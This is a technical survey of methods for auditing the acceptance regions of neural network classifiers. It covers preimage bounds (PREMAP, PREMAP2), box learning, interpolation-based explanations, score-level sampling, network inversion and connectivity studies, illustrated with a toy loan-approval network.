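PREMAP estimates how much of the region an under-approximation covers by dividing one sampled volume by another, so a reported coverage of 90% is not proven. Zhang and colleagues also use the bounds to check minimum-share claims, such as the 90% required for lot 1. They prove that this check never confirms a false claim, but the proof assumes exact volumes for the polytopes, and the published algorithm only estimates them. An auditor who wants to prove such a claim needs the exact volumes, which are hard to compute when there are many features.

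One test compared PREMAP with α,β-CROWN, a leading program for yes-or-no checks, on a network that classifies handwritten digits. The domain contained all images whose pixels each differed from a given image's by at most 0.04 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. α,β-CROWN ended without an answer after 267 seconds. PREMAP produced two polytopes in 3 seconds, and every sampled image lay in one of them. Zhang and colleagues describe this as covering 100% of the domain "up to sampling error". It doesn't prove that the label never changes, because the sample could miss a small uncovered part.

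### What PREMAP achieved

The table gives the number of polytopes and the time PREMAP needed when it split input features. For the first two tasks, the targets were 90% of the region's estimated volume for under-approximations and 110% for over-approximations. For the other three, which use controllers trained by trial and error, they were 75% and 125%. Up to one-fifth of an over-approximation at 125% can be rejected inputs.

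| Task | Inputs | Hidden units | Under-approximation | Over-approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 2 | 20 | 4 in 1.1 s | 4 in 1.1 s |
| Aircraft avoidance | 4 | 21 | 15 in 11 s | 1 in 1 s |
| Balancing a pole | 4 | 128 | 66 in 31 s | 22 in 11 s |
| Landing on the moon | 8 | 128 | 97 in 76 s | 90 in 72 s |
| Joining an aircraft formation | 8 | 512 | 677 in 590 s | 43 in 42 s |

For parking, the exact method took 53 minutes and returned 13 polytopes on average. It could not handle the three controllers. Over-approximations usually need fewer pieces, because the sides of each subregion already cut away much of the excess. The effort for the controllers also depends on the target. For the formation task, the number of polytopes rises steeply as the target approaches 100%.

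For the digit network, which has 784 inputs and six layers of 100 units, PREMAP split units. It bounded the correct label's region only among small changes to one image. When every pixel could change by up to 0.06, two polytopes covered the whole domain, judging by the sample. Reaching 75% coverage took 40 polytopes at 0.07, 290 at 0.08, and 563 at 0.09, where it took about six minutes. Going from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the volume of the domain by about 10^52 because the domain has 784 dimensions.

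A small increase in the size of the region can also make the method fail. In another test, the pixels in one patch could take any value while the rest of the image stayed fixed. With a patch of 7 by 7 pixels in the corner, seven polytopes covered 86% of the region. With one more row, 954 polytopes covered only 21%. Patches in the centre were even harder to cover, probably because central pixels influence more of the network's units.

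### What PREMAP2 changes

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents PREMAP2, a faster version of PREMAP that also handles convolutional networks. These networks apply the same small filters across an image, so they can have few weights but very many units.

The most effective change is to how the program picks the unit to split. The old rule picks the unit that divides the sample most evenly, which doesn't measure how much the bounds will improve. PREMAP2 instead combines four measures of the error that relaxation introduces. The simplest is the height of the upper line at z = 0, which is −lu/(u − l). For the lender, this is 0.5 for the gap unit and 0.25 for the debt unit, so by this measure the gap unit should be split first. The old rule ranks the two equally, because each unit is on in half of the square. Splitting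 the gap unit gives better bounds. The under-approximation is 0.50 either way, but the over-approximation shrinks to 0.8125, compared with 0.914 if the debt unit is split.

PREMAP2 also skips any part where the network accepts none of the sampled inputs, because an under-approximation can gain almost nothing there. If all the sampled inputs fall on one side of several possible splits, it makes those splits together. The team tested the changes separately and found that these shortcuts and the new choice of unit mattered most. A third change, which uses each split to narrow the possible ranges of units in earlier layers, helped only a little and may not justify the extra computation for large networks.

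The original program drew all its random inputs at the start, so every split left fewer in each part. PREMAP2 draws more when a part has too few. Since random inputs from the whole domain rarely land in a small part, PREMAP2 starts from an input already in the part, picks a random direction, and moves to a random point along that line within the part's outer bounds. Repeating this several times produces a nearly independent input.

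PREMAP2 can use these samples to compute confidence intervals for its volume estimates. It repeatedly redraws from the sampled inputs, recalculates the volumes, and measures how much they vary. With 2,000 samples per part, most of the 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide. An auditor therefore gets a proved set, an estimate of its size, and the likely error of that estimate.

PREMAP2 can also estimate probability mass by weighting the sampled inputs, as in importance sampling. Uneven weights make the sample less informative, and Björklund and colleagues measure this loss by the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². If one in ten of the lender's applicants has a debt above 0.5, inputs in the lower half of the square get a weight of 1.8 and those in the upper half get 0.2. A uniform sample of 1,000 then has an effective sample size of about 610.

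### How much faster it is

Björklund and colleagues compared under-approximations by the two programs, with a limit of ten minutes per case. Both split units instead of input features. The traffic-sign tests use colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in which a patch, from 3 by 3 to 6 by 6 pixels, can take any colours.

| Task | PREMAP | PREMAP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 0.94 s | 0.21 s |
| Aircraft avoidance | 3.9 s | 0.8 s |
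| Balancing a pole | 27% covered at the limit | 78% covered in 21 s |
| Landing on the moon | 49% covered at the limit | 75% covered in 30 s |
| Joining an aircraft formation | nothing covered at the limit | 47% covered at the limit |
| Traffic signs, three layers of 300 units | finished 50% of cases | finished 85% |
| Traffic signs, convolutional network | finished 36% of cases | finished 70% |

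Excluding the traffic-sign cases that need no splits, PREMAP2 finished 79% of cases for the first traffic-sign network and 68% for the convolutional one, compared with 32% and 30% for PREMAP. The convolutional network was harder, although it has fewer weights, because its first layer alone has 28,800 units. Over-approximations were much easier, and PREMAP2 finished 94% of cases for both networks. Many of these cases were trivial, because few patches change the label and the whole domain was already no more than 110% of the region's size.

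The comparison slightly understates how well the original program can do on the controllers, where it does better when it splits input features. For the formation task with the same domain, Zhang and colleagues reached 75% coverage in about three minutes by splitting input features, while PREMAP2, on different hardware, was at 47% after ten minutes. With few inputs, the kind of split can evidently matter more than the version of the program. Björklund and colleagues also apply PREMAP2 to fairness, unfamiliar inputs, explanations and attacks on images.

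### Inverse bound propagation

PREMAP calculates the range of each unit over all inputs in a subregion. Inverse bound propagation, which Kotha, Brix and colleagues proposed in 2023, calculates the range over only the inputs that could get the chosen label. This narrows the ranges and gives tighter lines, which may narrow the ranges again.

For the lender's network, the first over-approximation proves that every approved applicant in the lower half of the square has an income of at least their debt minus 0.125. Among these applicants, the gap unit's sum therefore ranges from −0.125 to 1, instead of from −0.5 to 1. With the new upper line, approval requires a gap of at least 0.156. Since that is positive, the unit must be on, and the next pass gives the exact condition, a gap of at least 0.25. Three passes make the bound for this half exact without another split. The bound for the upper half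 doesn't improve, because the network does approve an applicant with no income and a debt of 1, so the unit's range stays the same. The total over-approximation falls from 0.914 to 0.734.

The guarantee is as strong as PREMAP's, and the output is again a set of polytopes. Kotha and colleagues designed the method for over-approximations. It can also produce an under-approximation by enclosing the inputs that get other labels and taking the rest, but the result is harder to read than a list of accepted pieces.

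In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, inverse bound propagation beat PREMAP on parking, with an average over-approximation of 106% against 108% and a shorter running time. An updated version was much slower than PREMAP on two of the three controllers. For the formation task, it was still at 188% of the region's volume after six minutes, while PREMAP reached 123% in 9 seconds. For balancing a pole, it gave a tighter bound, 112% against 124%, but took almost 40 times as long. Zhang and colleagues attribute the worse results to its weaker choice of splits, and note that narrowing the ranges in every layer takes time that grows with the square of the network's depth. On a network with two inputs and two layers of 200 units, Björklund and colleagues report that PREMAP2 reached 110% in 2.9 seconds on an ordinary processor, compared with a published 12 seconds for inverse bound propagation to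 reach 114% on a graphics processor. Combining the narrower ranges of inverse bound propagation with PREMAP's splitting seems promising, but Zhang and colleagues leave this to future work.

### Learning boxes from samples

An auditor who can accept a small chance of error may not need the network's weights. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) describes RF-ProVe, a method that needs only the network's labels. It labels 20,000 random inputs and trains a random forest on them. Each tree divides the input space into boxes, and RF-ProVe collects those whose training inputs were all accepted. It then tests each box with fresh random inputs and discards the box if the network rejects any of them.

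The number of test inputs comes from the formula for a sample without a hit, with rejected inputs as the hits. If a box with less than a share R of accepted inputs should pass with a probability of at most δ, the number is

n = ln δ / ln R

For R = 99.5% and δ = 0.1%, the test takes 1,379 inputs. If a box passes, the classifier very likely accepts at least 99.5% of it, though the remaining 0.5% can be anywhere in the box.

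This guarantee applies to each box separately, so among thousands of candidates a few bad boxes could pass. A box that already contains enough training inputs skips the fresh test. The formula assumes independent inputs, but the program chose the box because those training inputs were accepted. Marzari and colleagues also prove a theorem about how much of the region the boxes cover, but with eight input variables and the tree depth they used, it would require more than 10^15 training inputs. They estimate the coverage they report by sampling, as PREMAP does.

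For the formation task, 136 boxes covered 90% of the region in 66 seconds, with 0.3% wrongly included. Without the fresh test, the share of wrong inputs was 3.4%. In the same comparison, PREMAP included no wrong inputs but covered 79% of the region, using 1,002 polytopes and taking 656 seconds. In a separate test on artificial problems with up to 30 inputs, Marzari and colleagues report coverage above 75% and errors below 5%.

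Boxes are also the easiest of these outputs to read, because each side is a limit on a single feature. Two boxes cover 78% of the lender's acceptance region, and together they give the rule "debt of at least 0.75 or income of at least 0.75". Anyone at the lender could see that this rule wrongly accepts applicants with high debt, whatever their income. The rest of the region has a diagonal edge, which boxes can follow only in steps.

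### Growing a region from one example

*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) starts from one input and expands it into a region where every input is proved to get the same label. A logic solver is given three statements: the features have exactly this input's values, the network behaves as its weights specify, and the label differs from the one the network gave this input. These statements contradict each other, and the solver produces a proof of the contradiction.

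A technique called Craig interpolation extracts from the proof a condition on the features that is true of the original input and contradicts the other statements. Every input that meets the condition must therefore get the same label. For the lender's hopeless applicant, with income 0.1 and debt 0.9, the condition could be "debt of at least 0.75". An auditor could conclude from this that the approval did not depend on the applicant's income. For the sound applicant, with income 0.9 and debt 0.3, the condition could be "income at least 0.25 above debt".

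The guarantee is a full proof, but the solver can extract many conditions from one contradiction, and some are useless. Labbaf and colleagues tried five algorithms, and one always returned only the original input. The others usually let all the features vary. This took 0.04 seconds per patient for a heart-attack classifier with 13 features and 50 hidden units, and about 10 seconds for a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 200 hidden units.

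Unlike boxes, the conditions can combine features, such as age and cholesterol, but they can also be unreadable. The heart-attack conditions typically had 51 inequalities, and those for digits had 209, or about 67,000 with the algorithm designed to find the largest regions. Removing unnecessary inequalities reduced the 51 to about 4 on average, but it took 17 seconds per patient and did not finish in the time allowed on the larger networks. Labbaf and colleagues therefore suggest letting only two or three features vary at a time and fixing the rest at the patient's values. The result is readable but applies only to people who match the patient on all the other features.

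The running time depends little on the number of inputs. Labbaf and colleagues tested images of up to 50 by 50 pixels with two layers of 50 units. The running time grows faster with depth, because their solver has no shortcuts for neural networks. The auditor also learns nothing about the rest of the acceptance region from a region grown from one example, and so needs many examples.

| Method | Guarantee | Output | Largest case | Readability |
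|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP and PREMAP2 | proved bounds from inside and outside, with estimated volumes | polytopes that don't overlap | image patches up to 6 by 6 pixels, convolutional network | good for a few inputs, poor for images |
| Inverse bound propagation | proved bound, mainly from outside | polytopes | 8 inputs and 512 units, with a loose bound | similar to PREMAP, worse for bounds from inside |
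| RF-ProVe | each box very probably at least 99.5% accepted | boxes, which may overlap | 8 inputs and 512 units; 30 inputs in artificial tests | best, if there are few boxes |
| Space explanations | proved bound from inside, around one example | combinations of linear inequalities | 784 inputs and 200 units; 2,500 inputs with 100 units | from about 4 inequalities to 67,000 |

### How far proof scales in 2026

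Checking a yes-or-no property is easier than describing a region, so it can be done for larger networks. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) reports a complete proof of one such property for a large residual network (a deep convolutional design) that sorts small colour images into 100 categories. The property comes from the 2024 benchmarks of an annual verification competition.

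They identify the memory of graphics processors as the main practical limit. Standard programs keep the network's weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on a single processor. A network with 4,096 inputs and one layer of 262,144 units needs about 27 gigabytes when the program bounds 2,048 cases at once. Dividing the calculation between two processors halves the memory each one needs, but in deeper networks the programs fall back on the crude minimum-and-maximum method for some layers. In a network with six layers of 256 units, this shifted the bounds by more than 700, which made them practically useless.

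Vorobyov and Ilyushin get identical bounds by dividing only the stored weights and reassembling each layer when the program needs it. This cuts peak memory by 34–39% in wide networks. But once the program starts splitting units, the adjustable slopes take up more memory than the weights. PREMAP2 adjusts slopes in the same way, so it probably has the same problem.

The methods are much more limited when bounding whole regions. The largest domains that PREMAP could bound without starting from a particular example had about eight inputs, and the experiments restricted each input to a limited range. For image classifiers, PREMAP and PREMAP2 bound a label's region only among variations of one given image, such as slight noise or a small patch. None of the experiments bounds the set of all pictures that a network labels "dog", or the set of all prompts to which a language model gives a certain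 answer. Björklund and colleagues list larger convolutional networks and transformers, the design behind most language models, as future work.

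## Finding and reading members of the region

When a region is too complex to compute or bound, an auditor can still collect and examine inputs the network accepts. For an image classifier, drawing inputs at random rarely helps, because almost every random array of pixels is static, and a network tends to give all static similar scores. The auditor has to search for accepted inputs, and the conclusions they can draw depend on how they searched.

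### Sampling every score level

*Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces a sampler that spends equal time at every score a classifier can give. The sampler collects examples at each score level and estimates how many inputs in the whole domain lie there. It adapts an algorithm physicists use to count the states of a physical system at each energy.

Suppose the auditor divides the lender's scores into four levels:

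| Score | Share of possible applicants | Share of these who deserve a loan |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | 14/32 | 0% |
| 0 to 0.25 | 14/32 | 36% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 3/32 | 100% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 1/32 | 100% |

The sampler estimates the middle column in these steps:

1. Give every level the same estimated count.
2. Start from any input and propose a small change, such as a new value for one pixel.
3. If the estimated count of the changed input's level is no higher than that of the current one, move there. If it is r times as high, move with probability 1/r.
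4. Whether or not the input changed, multiply the estimated count of its level by a fixed factor.
5. Propose further changes until all levels have had about the same number of visits. Then replace the factor with its square root and start another round.

Each visit to a level raises its estimated count, which makes the sampler less likely to return and pushes it towards levels it has rarely visited. Once the estimates match the true proportions, the sampler spends equal time at every level. In the lender example, it would then accept every proposed move from the bottom level to the top, but only one in 14 from the top to the bottom. A quarter of its samples would come from the top level, although only 1/32 of possible applicants are there.

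Random pixel changes are too slow for images. On a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the original algorithm took around ten days to run 60 million steps and covered only scores from about −55 to −53. Liu and colleagues use the network's gradient, which shows how the score responds to each pixel, to favour changes that lead to rarely visited scores. The rule for accepting a move corrects for this preference. Their version covered scores from −55 to 18 within two rounds.

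The sampler was tested on a small network for black-and-white images of 5 by 5 pixels. There are only about 34 million such images, so the network could also be run on all of them. The sampler's counts almost exactly matched the counts from this full run.

The digit network is 97.8% accurate on test images, and a high score means "1". Most of the 256^784 possible images score around −55, while the test digits score between −20 and 12. Liu and colleagues report that images scoring −20 are rarer than images at the most common score by a factor of about e^2000, and images scoring 18 by a factor of e^5500. The second figure can't be right, because there are only about e^4347 possible images. It would mean that less than one image scores 18, yet the sampler found some. The estimates for the rarest scores were evidently still far off. Liu and colleagues have no proof that their combination of two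 algorithms converges, and a run on a larger network, ResNet-18, had not converged when they reported it.

They also collected 200 images from each five-point score range, taking samples 50,000 pixel changes apart to avoid near-copies. They found no recognisable digit in the highest-scoring group or the five lowest-scoring groups. Black backgrounds became more common as the score rose, so they suspected that the network relies heavily on the background.

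### Asking people to label the samples

In a follow-up, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OMNIINPUT*, turned such samples into an estimate of precision over the whole input domain. People rate each sampled image from 0 (not the chosen label at all) to 1 (clearly the chosen label). The average rating at score level z is r(z), and the sampler supplies ρ(z), the share of all inputs at that level. If the classifier accepts scores of at least λ, its precision is

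Σ r(z)ρ(z) / Σ ρ(z), with both sums over the levels z ≥ λ

For the lender, the three accepted levels have ratings of 5/14, 1 and 1, and their shares are in the ratio 14 : 3 : 1. Weighting the ratings by these shares gives the correct precision, (5 + 3 + 1)/18 = 50%. Without the weights, the average rating would be 79%, because the sampler heavily oversamples the two small levels, which contain no mistakes.

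The upper sum is also proportional to recall. Nobody knows how many of the possible images are 1s, so the method can't give recall as a percentage, but it can compare the recall of two networks with the same domain.

The experiments used 200 to 600 score levels with at least 50 samples each, so rating all of them takes 10,000 judgements or more. In a test with 40 levels, the results settled after 40 to 50 ratings per level. Three people who rated the same images disagreed to varying degrees about the samples from most of the networks. They agreed about the convolutional digit network because its samples contained nothing that looked like a digit.

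That network had a test accuracy of 97.87%, but its precision was close to zero at every threshold. The best result came from a ResNet trained on digits with added noise, with a test accuracy of 99.95%. Its samples with scores of 40 to 43 looked like noisy 1s and got average ratings of 0.83 to 0.90. A ResNet that distinguishes aeroplanes from cars had 93.34% accuracy, but its precision was again close to zero. Liu and colleagues also tested a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with 91% accuracy. The texts it rated as positive were strings of unrelated words that included a few like "dazzling".

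They tried to replace the human raters with an automatic measure of how closely images resemble real ones. The convolutional network's meaningless samples scored slightly better on this measure than the recognisable 1s from the noise-trained ResNet.

A precision near zero doesn't by itself show that a network is bad. Almost all possible images are static, and a network with only the labels "0" and "1" has to label static as one or the other. So even in a good network, at least one of the two regions must be almost entirely static. The noise-trained ResNet shows that this needn't be true of both.

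The counts also differ so much between levels that the most crowded accepted level decides the result. For the convolutional network, the count falls steadily as the score rises, so its precision at any threshold depends almost entirely on the images that score just above it. Large errors in the counts for less crowded levels therefore hardly matter. The number of ratings matters more, because even if none of 50 rated images at the crowded level shows a digit, up to about 6% of the images there could still be digits.

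### Inverting the network

An auditor who needs only a few accepted inputs can start from the desired output and work backward to the inputs. *Inverting Neural Networks* (Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues, 2026) presents two ways to do this for networks that classify handwritten digits.

The forward method starts with a random image and repeatedly adjusts all its pixels until the network's output matches the target. It works with any network whose gradients the auditor can compute. The backward method inverts the network layer by layer. It first finds scores that would produce the target confidences, then values in the previous layer that would produce those scores, and so on down to the pixels.

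Many inputs usually produce the same output from a layer, so the backward method picks among them at random. The lender's gap unit depends only on income minus debt, so someone with income 0.9 and debt 0.3 gets the same score as someone with income 0.7 and debt 0.1. When a layer turns 784 pixels into ten scores, at least 774 independent directions of change in the pixels have no effect on the scores. The backward method adds random amounts of these changes, then runs the finished image through the network to check the result. It only works with units whose effect it can reverse, which excludes ReLU units because they turn every negative number into zero.

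All the images that Pattichis and colleagues show got at least 90% confidence for the requested digit. The images for a one-layer network looked a little like digits. Those for networks with two or six layers looked like random noise, as did those for two vision transformers with accuracies of 95.7% and 99.8%. Earlier methods produced images much closer to real digits, but they started the search from training images. The choice of starting point can therefore make a region look more sensible than it is.

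To keep the calculation stable, the backward method drops the directions to which a layer responds only weakly, so Pattichis and colleagues' claim that it can generate every image with the requested output seems too strong. Neither method, as published, keeps pixels within the range an image file can store. An auditor who needs images that can be uploaded should add a step that does this, or check the finished images. Unlike the score-level sampler, inversion gives no estimate of how common its examples are.

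### Searching in words

Noise-like images show that a region contains nonsense, but it is hard to learn anything else from them. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) searches among descriptions instead, and needs only the classifier's output probabilities. In each round, a text-to-image model draws a picture from a short description, and the classifier gives its confidence in the chosen label. A language model then suggests an edit based on a message such as "confidence improved, make small changes", and a second language model rewrites the description. The search begins with "a picture of a random object" and runs for up to 1,000 rounds.

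UNBOX also splits successful descriptions into single words, draws a picture from each, and reports the five words whose pictures get the highest confidence. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the label "snorkel" often responded to water, waves or sea animals without a snorkel. For a vision transformer, "space bar" responded to scenes of people typing, whether or not the key was visible, and "library" to classrooms and notice boards. Carnemolla and colleagues partly based these interpretations on heat maps of the pixels that influenced the network. These maps require access to the network's internals, so an auditor with only the probabilities would have to rely on the words and pictures.

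UNBOX's five words scored 0.64 for the ResNet and 0.49 for the transformer on similarity to the label's name, where random words score 0.03. CLIPDissect, a method that uses the weights and a collection of images, scored 0.77 and 0.27. These scores are hard to interpret because if a network recognises snorkels by the water, "water" is a correct answer that lowers the score.

A test on a known fault is more convincing. In the Waterbirds collection, most land birds appear against land and most water birds against water, so networks learn to use the background. The search, starting from "a picture of a bird", found "branch" for land birds and "water" for water birds. Carnemolla and colleagues used such words to sort the training pictures into groups, then retrained the network with more emphasis on the groups it handled badly. Accuracy on the worst group was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary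 training and 89.9% when the true groups were known.

The search works poorly when a network relies on features that are hard to describe. It failed for "howler monkey", a label whose ImageNet pictures often show dense foliage with subtle textures. It is also slow, since each round takes about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics processors and a single label can take four hours.

In the ImageNet tests, UNBOX kept any description whose picture got a confidence of at least 1% in the chosen label. Such a picture may well get a different label, which would put it outside the acceptance region. Before citing "water" as a fault in the "snorkel" class, the auditor should check that the network labels some pictures of water without a snorkel as "snorkel".

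### Unrestricted and realistic search

The score-level sampler and the inversion methods can return any array of pixels, so they show what the network accepts. As with random feature lists, their results matter most when outsiders can send inputs directly. If the network only receives photographs, a classroom photo that it labels "library" is a more serious finding than static with the same label, because a user could easily take that photo.

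But a realistic search can find only what the image generator draws. If the generator nearly always draws snorkels with water, the auditor will see few snorkels on a table and may not learn how the network labels them. If it draws some subject badly, the search may miss faults that real photographs of the subject would trigger. The pictures are also plausible only relative to the generator, and may differ greatly from the camera images the network receives in use.

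In the lender's case, such a gap could hide every wrongful approval. A generator trained on past applicants would probably produce only applicants with debts of at most 0.5, because the past data contains no others. These applicants would look realistic, and every approval among them would be correct. An unrestricted search of the square would find the wrongful approvals almost immediately. It therefore makes sense to run both kinds of search, then check whether anyone could submit each strange result.

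### Exploring from known members

An auditor could also start from an input that the network accepts and keep changing it slightly without leaving the region. This can reach the whole region only if the region is connected, meaning that a continuous path inside it joins any two of its members.

The lender's region is connected on the full square. But if the lender offers this loan only to people with incomes up to 0.7, the region splits in two. One piece contains applicants whose incomes are at least 0.25 above their debts, all of whom deserve the loan. The other contains everyone with a debt of at least 0.75, none of whom deserve it. The network approves nobody with a debt between 0.45 and 0.75, so an auditor who started from a deserving applicant and stayed inside the region would never find the fault, even though the faulty piece is larger. The score-level sampler can cross the gap because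 it also visits refused applicants.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, looked for such gaps in CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. They took two images with the same label and checked the labels along the straight line between them, where one image gradually blends into the other. If some blends got a different label, they moved the midpoint slightly to bring it back into the region and repeated the check on each half of the path.

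The tests covered 1,000 pairs of images in each of three settings. One image in each pair was ordinary. The other was a second ordinary image with the same label, an image from another class altered to get that label, or random noise altered in the same way. Every pair was connected by a path along which the label stayed the same. Paths between two ordinary images were usually almost straight, and a random blend of two such images kept the label about 80% of the time. Blends of five or more usually did not, which shows that the regions, though connected in these tests, are not convex.

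Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for paths between images along which GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, stays about 99.9% confident. A path between two ordinary images typically needed one bend, and paths to altered images needed more. They also measured the lowest confidence on the straight line between the two images, for 5,000 pairs of each kind. It was typically about 17% for two ordinary images and 0.25% when one was altered.

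Vrabel and colleagues conjecture that acceptance regions are connected because of the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, and that untrained networks have connected regions too. Their argument uses percolation theory, which studies when randomly opened cells of a grid join up. With more dimensions, each cell has more neighbours, so a smaller share of open cells is enough to form one huge cluster. If they are right, an auditor who finds a connected region can infer almost nothing from it about what the network has learned.

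### Loops and holes

A region is simply connected if it is connected and every loop inside it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. A disc is simply connected but a ring is not, because a loop around the hole can't shrink to a point without crossing the hole. This might matter to an auditor because two different paths between the same two images form a loop. If the region is simply connected, one path can gradually change into the other while every image along the way keeps the chosen label.

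Swaminathan and Akgün filled 6,000 loops without a failure, which is the best evidence so far that the regions of image classifiers have this property. Their program covers each loop with four-sided patches. It checks each larger patch at a grid of points, and if any point has the wrong label, it divides the patch into four and moves any new corner with the wrong label back into the region. It accepts the smallest patches, which are at most half a grey level across, if all four corners have the right label. One grey level means changing every pixel by one step on the usual scale of 256.

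To find out what this resolution can miss, they built an artificial region with a hole of known size. The program correctly failed to fill a loop around the hole when the hole's radius was at least half a grey level, but it filled the loop and missed the hole when the radius was a quarter of a grey level or less. They also checked two finished surfaces at 8,450 points and found six with the wrong label, all inside the smallest patches, so even an accepted surface can have tiny gaps.

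Training seems to affect whether the program can fill a loop. For a smaller collection of images, it filled all 2,000 loops in trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in untrained ones. It stopped on the other 643 because it ran out of permitted subdivisions, so those loops may not surround holes. The comparison is also imperfect because the untrained networks gave nearly every image the same label until the researchers adjusted the networks' scores.

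### Limits of the sampled paths

These experiments don't prove that any region is connected. Fawzi and colleagues checked labels only at sampled points along each path, so a path could leave the region briefly between samples. Even a path that never leaves the region shows only that its two ends lie in the same connected piece.

By the usual formula for a sample with no failures, 1,000 successes imply with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of pairs drawn in the same way lack a path. If a region had a separate piece containing a share p of the images drawn, a random pair would have one image on each side of the gap with probability 2p(1 − p), so p could be at most about 0.15%. But the pairs came from a collection with 1,000 labels, which leaves very few for any single region, and the test would miss any piece that contains none of the images drawn. The altered noise images extend the test somewhat,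 but the search that produces them may always end in the same piece. Swaminathan and Akgün's loops are also limited because they all start from ordinary images.

### Connected nonsense

Even if a region is in one piece, most of it may be unrelated to its label. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) started with a picture of a goose that a ResNet-50 labels correctly and moved it towards a picture of a Scottish terrier. At each step, they removed the part of the change that would affect the network's confidence in "goose" and added a small correction to keep that confidence high. The final picture looks like a terrier to a person, but the network labels it and every picture along the way "goose" with very high confidence.

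They repeated this for every pair among five images from different classes, such as a meerkat and a cleaver. They could turn almost every starting image into a near-copy of any other without losing its label. The straight line from start to finish usually stayed in the region too, so they describe the regions as star-like, with long arms reaching from a central image towards images of other classes. The arms end abruptly, with confidence falling quickly just past the final image.

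Networks trained to resist small alterations behaved the same way. Their confidence even stayed high over a large part of the triangle whose corners are the starting image and two such near-copies. The method helps an auditor find bad members of the region by starting from a good one. It also shows why a path between two accepted images is no evidence that the images along it, or at its other end, deserve the label.

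### What inspected examples prove

A single bad member proves that the network has a fault. However the auditor found it, they can submit it again and show that it gets the label. But the input has to lie in the stated domain. Search methods often work with numbers more precise than an image file can store, and rounding may change the label. Swaminathan and Akgün used an image only if it kept its label after being saved and reloaded, which is a sensible check for any example in an audit report. People also have to agree that the input should not have the label, which is easy for static but harder for a blurred digit.

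Good examples prove much less than bad ones. An auditor who draws 300 accepted inputs independently from a stated distribution and finds no bad ones can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of accepted inputs from that distribution are bad. If the examples come from a search that favours certain inputs, the auditor can't calculate such a bound without correcting for that bias, as OMNIINPUT does with weights.

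Looking only at the highest-scoring examples can be misleading. None of the lender's wrongful approvals scores above 0.25, so a search for the strongest "approve" would end at an ideal applicant, with income 1 and debt 0, and miss them. The auditor should also look at inputs that barely qualify.

Examples can suggest why a network accepts an input, but the explanation has to be tested separately. The black backgrounds in the digit samples could mean that the network relies on the background, or on something that usually accompanies a black background. Liu and colleagues call for more rigorous experiments. An auditor could change only the background of some real digits and see whether the network's labels change.

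A search that finds no bad member may have missed a separate piece of the region, or a fault that the search method can't express, like the foliage around the howler monkeys. Only an exact computation or an over-approximation can rule out bad members.

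## What a region-level audit adds to accuracy

A region-level audit takes far more work than measuring accuracy on a test set, so it has to find faults that the test set misses. The argument that it can do so has four premises:

1. Accuracy on a test set fixes a classifier's behaviour only where the test distribution has probability mass.
2. A classifier in use receives inputs from outside that distribution.
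3. An auditor can obtain the acceptance region, or useful bounds on it.
4. Someone can say which members of the region do not belong there.

There are hidden faults worth looking for only if claims 1 and 2 are true, and people can find them only if 3 and 4 are also true. All four are true for the lender if its test set contains no debts above 0.5 and people with such debts then apply. For most other classifiers, at least one of the claims can be disputed.

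### What correct answers leave open

Consider a family of networks that includes the lender's:

score = ReLU(x1 − x2) + c · ReLU(x2 − 0.5) − 0.25

The lender's network has c = 1. With c = 0, the network follows the lender's rule exactly. With c = −1, it never approves an undeserving applicant, but it refuses half of the deserving applicants with debts above 0.5. All three networks give the same answer for every applicant with a debt of at most 0.5, so testing them only on such applicants cannot reveal their differences.

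Test answers can reveal a lot about untested inputs if the auditor knows what kind of function the classifier is. A linear classifier has one weight per feature and a constant, so a moderate number of answers nearly fixes its behaviour everywhere. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) gives an extreme case, in which an auditor wants to know whether a linear classifier ever relies on a certain feature, such as a postcode that may stand in for race. The model's owner keeps the weights secret but answers each query with a label and a "counterfactual", the nearest input that gets a different label. One query is enough, because the line from an input to its counterfactual runs parallel to the weight vector. If the two inputs have the same postcode, the postcode's weight is zero and it never affects any label.

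This shortcut fails for the lender's network, which is not linear. The hopeless applicant has income 0.1 and debt 0.9, and the nearest input that the network refuses has income 0.1 and debt 0.75. Only the debt differs, so the shortcut would imply that income never affects the decision, but it does when debt is below 0.5.

If a classifier is very flexible, its answers on test inputs may reveal nothing about its answers on other inputs. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) describes a group of 2n possible applicants and a family of models that can give them any combination of labels. An auditor who queries n of the applicants learns nothing about the other n. After passing the audit, a company could switch to a model that gives the queried applicants the same labels but changes the group's approval rate by up to 50 percentage points.

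Real networks fall somewhere between a linear classifier and this worst case, since training doesn't result in arbitrary labels for unseen inputs. But those labels can still vary widely between classifiers. The four face-login classifiers of Zhao and colleagues accepted between 1% and 78% of random feature lists.

### Filters for unfamiliar inputs

Inputs unlike the test set are easy to find. Björklund and colleagues show a traffic sign with graffiti on it and another with a sunbeam across it. A developer could put a filter in front of the classifier so that it never labels unfamiliar inputs.

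The filter, however, is also a classifier, with the labels "familiar" and "unfamiliar", and it can make mistakes too. The system accepts an input only if the filter passes it and the classifier gives it the chosen label, so the system's acceptance region is the overlap of the filter's and the classifier's.

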